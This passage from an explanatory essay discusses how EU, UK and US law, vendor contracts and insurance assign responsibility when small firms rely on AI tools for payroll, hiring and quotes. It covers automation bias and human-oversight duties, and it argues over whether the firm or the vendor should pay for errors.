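The firm must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers that it is using the system on them. If the firm has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must stop using the system and alert the vendor and the regulator.

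Much of this resembles the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues propose. The Act is also meant to give small firms some of the information they lack, help that subpostmasters using Horizon did not have. The vendor must state the system's accuracy and known limitations in the instructions, and an owner could use a published error rate to work out how many outputs are worth checking. If the vendor finds that the system breaks the rules, the vendor must correct or withdraw it and, where applicable, inform the firms using it.

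The Act requires a firm to intervene when it has "reason to consider" that something is wrong, but an owner who never notices a problem has no reason to suspend the tool. The Act also doesn't say how competent an overseer must be, so a 12-person shop can't tell in advance whether its owner qualifies.

Small firms get some relief on fines. For most breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, and small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments. A shop with a turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €30,000, which is serious but would not automatically close the business.

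### Writing automation bias into law

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act is apparently the first EU law to name a specific cognitive bias, and that it assigns responsibility for that bias awkwardly. The vendor must help overseers stay aware of the bias, but the firm controls many of its causes, such as tiredness, workload and training. For example, a vendor's on-screen warning can't stop an owner from approving the payroll at midnight. Laux and Ruschemeier think the firm's duty to provide competent oversight should include dealing with the causes it controls.

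They also object that the law requires awareness instead of fewer mistakes, and they expect some vendors to treat the duty as mere notification. The flight-aid experiments partly support them, because reminders to verify made no clear difference, although teaching students about the bias helped somewhat.

Enforcement would be hard too. One bad approval is weak evidence of inattention, because even careful reviewers miss many errors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in the records, such as the times of successive approvals. If the owner approved 20 customer replies in 40 seconds, the inattention would be obvious. But that evidence would count against the owner, and it wouldn't show whether a badly designed screen had encouraged careless approval.

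A law that addresses only excessive trust in AI could also push vendors towards designs that make people reject correct answers. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer technical standards that refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including the tendency to distrust algorithms. This seems right, although a small firm would depend on its vendor to turn that research into a usable screen.

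Their most practical criticism is that a vendor can exempt its own tool from being high-risk by deciding that it only supports a human assessment. People may follow a supporting tool just as readily, but once it is exempt, the vendor no longer has to address automation bias.

### When approval counts as a human decision

European data protection law addresses the problem by protecting the person affected. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Rejecting a job application would normally count as a significant effect, but refusing a $30 refund probably wouldn't.

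Having a person make the final decision doesn't necessarily avoid the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court looked at whether the score had in practice determined the lender's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a firm could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making an automated decision under the GDPR. A likely example is an owner who rejects every applicant the tool ranks below tenth without reading their applications.

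Britain loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Firms can now make most decisions that significantly affect people this way if they tell the person, let them respond to and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. These conditions suit a small firm better than a duty to review everything, because the owner can concentrate on the people who object, but they do little for those who don't realise that the decision was wrong.

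Colorado's 2024 AI law, which aimed to prevent discrimination in important decisions in areas such as employment and lending, set lighter duties for small firms. Those with fewer than 50 full-time employees didn't have to run a risk-management programme or write their own impact assessments, provided they used the tool as its developer intended and didn't train it on their own data. They still had to notify the people affected and offer an appeal. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and continued to argue about its scope, so these rules may have changed. The exemption is sound in principle, because a small firm can hear an appeal far more easily than it can assess a model. The EU's AI Act has no comparable exemption for small firms that deploy AI.

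### Contracts and insurance

When a tool's mistake costs the firm money, its contract with the vendor largely determines who bears the loss. Thrift says that standard technology contracts exclude damages such as lost profits and regulatory fines, and that vendors' terms disclaim responsibility for accuracy. Many contracts also cap the vendor's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, if the shop pays $100 a month, it could recover at most $1,200 of a $6,000 loss, and only if the vendor was at fault under the contract.

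A large company can negotiate these terms, but a shop usually has to accept them. A few laws help. British courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability in a supplier's standard terms, and Australian courts can strike out unfair standard terms in contracts with firms that have fewer than 100 employees. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, won't help the shop because they let individuals claim for injury and certain property damage but don't let businesses claim for lost money.

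Insurance fills only part of the gap. Thrift reports that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broader one removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising-related harm, such as defamation, when it arises from AI output. The narrower one removes cover only for advertising-related harm. A policy could therefore look much the same after renewal but no longer cover an AI-written advertisement that defames a competitor.

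Thrift, who writes for an accounting-software company, presents mispriced quotes and bad advice as part of this new gap. But for the shop's main risks, much of the gap already existed. General liability policies mostly cover injury, damage and a short list of other harms, and they don't normally pay for underpaid wages or goods sold too cheaply. An owner should ask a broker specifically about those losses, not just whether the policy excludes AI.

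Some insurers now sell separate cover. HSB, part of the insurance group Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized firms in March 2026. According to Thrift, it can cover a business that has to honour a wrong price quoted by AI. Thrift also says insurers look at how well a firm can document its controls, so the time-clock comparisons and spot checks might lower the premium as well as catch errors.

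Such a policy makes most sense for a rare, large loss, such as a badly wrong quote for a $50,000 order. It is much less useful against a tool that loses the shop $60 a month, because each loss would probably fall below the deductible, and the owner can't claim for losses that nobody notices.

### Should the firm or the vendor pay?

The first argument for holding the firm liable is that an employee who is missing overtime pay knows who the employer is, and shouldn't have to work out whether the error came from Claude, Gusto or a spreadsheet. The firm also chose the tool, benefits from it and knows its own pay rules. If the vendor paid for every mistake, the owner would have less reason to spend three minutes checking a payslip.

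The argument for holding the vendor answerable is that it can test the product, see faults across thousands of customers and fix them for everyone, while the firm can do none of these. American courts have begun to consider claims made directly against vendors. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim against a seller of hiring software to proceed in 2024, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. That theory lets rejected applicants sue the vendor too, but it doesn't release the employers from liability.

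Who should pay depends largely on the kind of fault. Suppose a payroll tool has a hidden fault that will cost 5% of the 10,000 shops using it $500 each, and a $60,000 test would find it. The total loss is $250,000, so the test is worth doing. But each shop's expected loss is only $25, which wouldn't justify even an hour of the owner's time at $30. If the shops bear the losses, neither they nor the vendor has a strong financial reason to look for the fault, so the vendor should pay. The shop should pay when the error comes from a Saturday pay rate that the owner never wrote down, because no test by the vendor could reveal it and the owner could catch it in minutes.

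A reasonable compromise is for the firm to pay the employee or customer first, then recover the money from the vendor if the product was at fault. But this works only if firms discover the fault. If only one affected shop in ten notices and claims, the vendor expects to pay $25,000, so the $60,000 test again costs more than it would save.

If only one shop in ten notices a fault and claims, a court could make the vendor pay each claimant ten times its loss, but it would have to guess how many shops hadn't noticed. It would be simpler to require vendors to tell every affected customer when they find a fault. The EU's AI Act does roughly this for high-risk systems that break its rules. Ordinary bookkeeping and refund tools fall outside that duty, so an owner who wants the same warning needs a vendor that will promise it in the contract.
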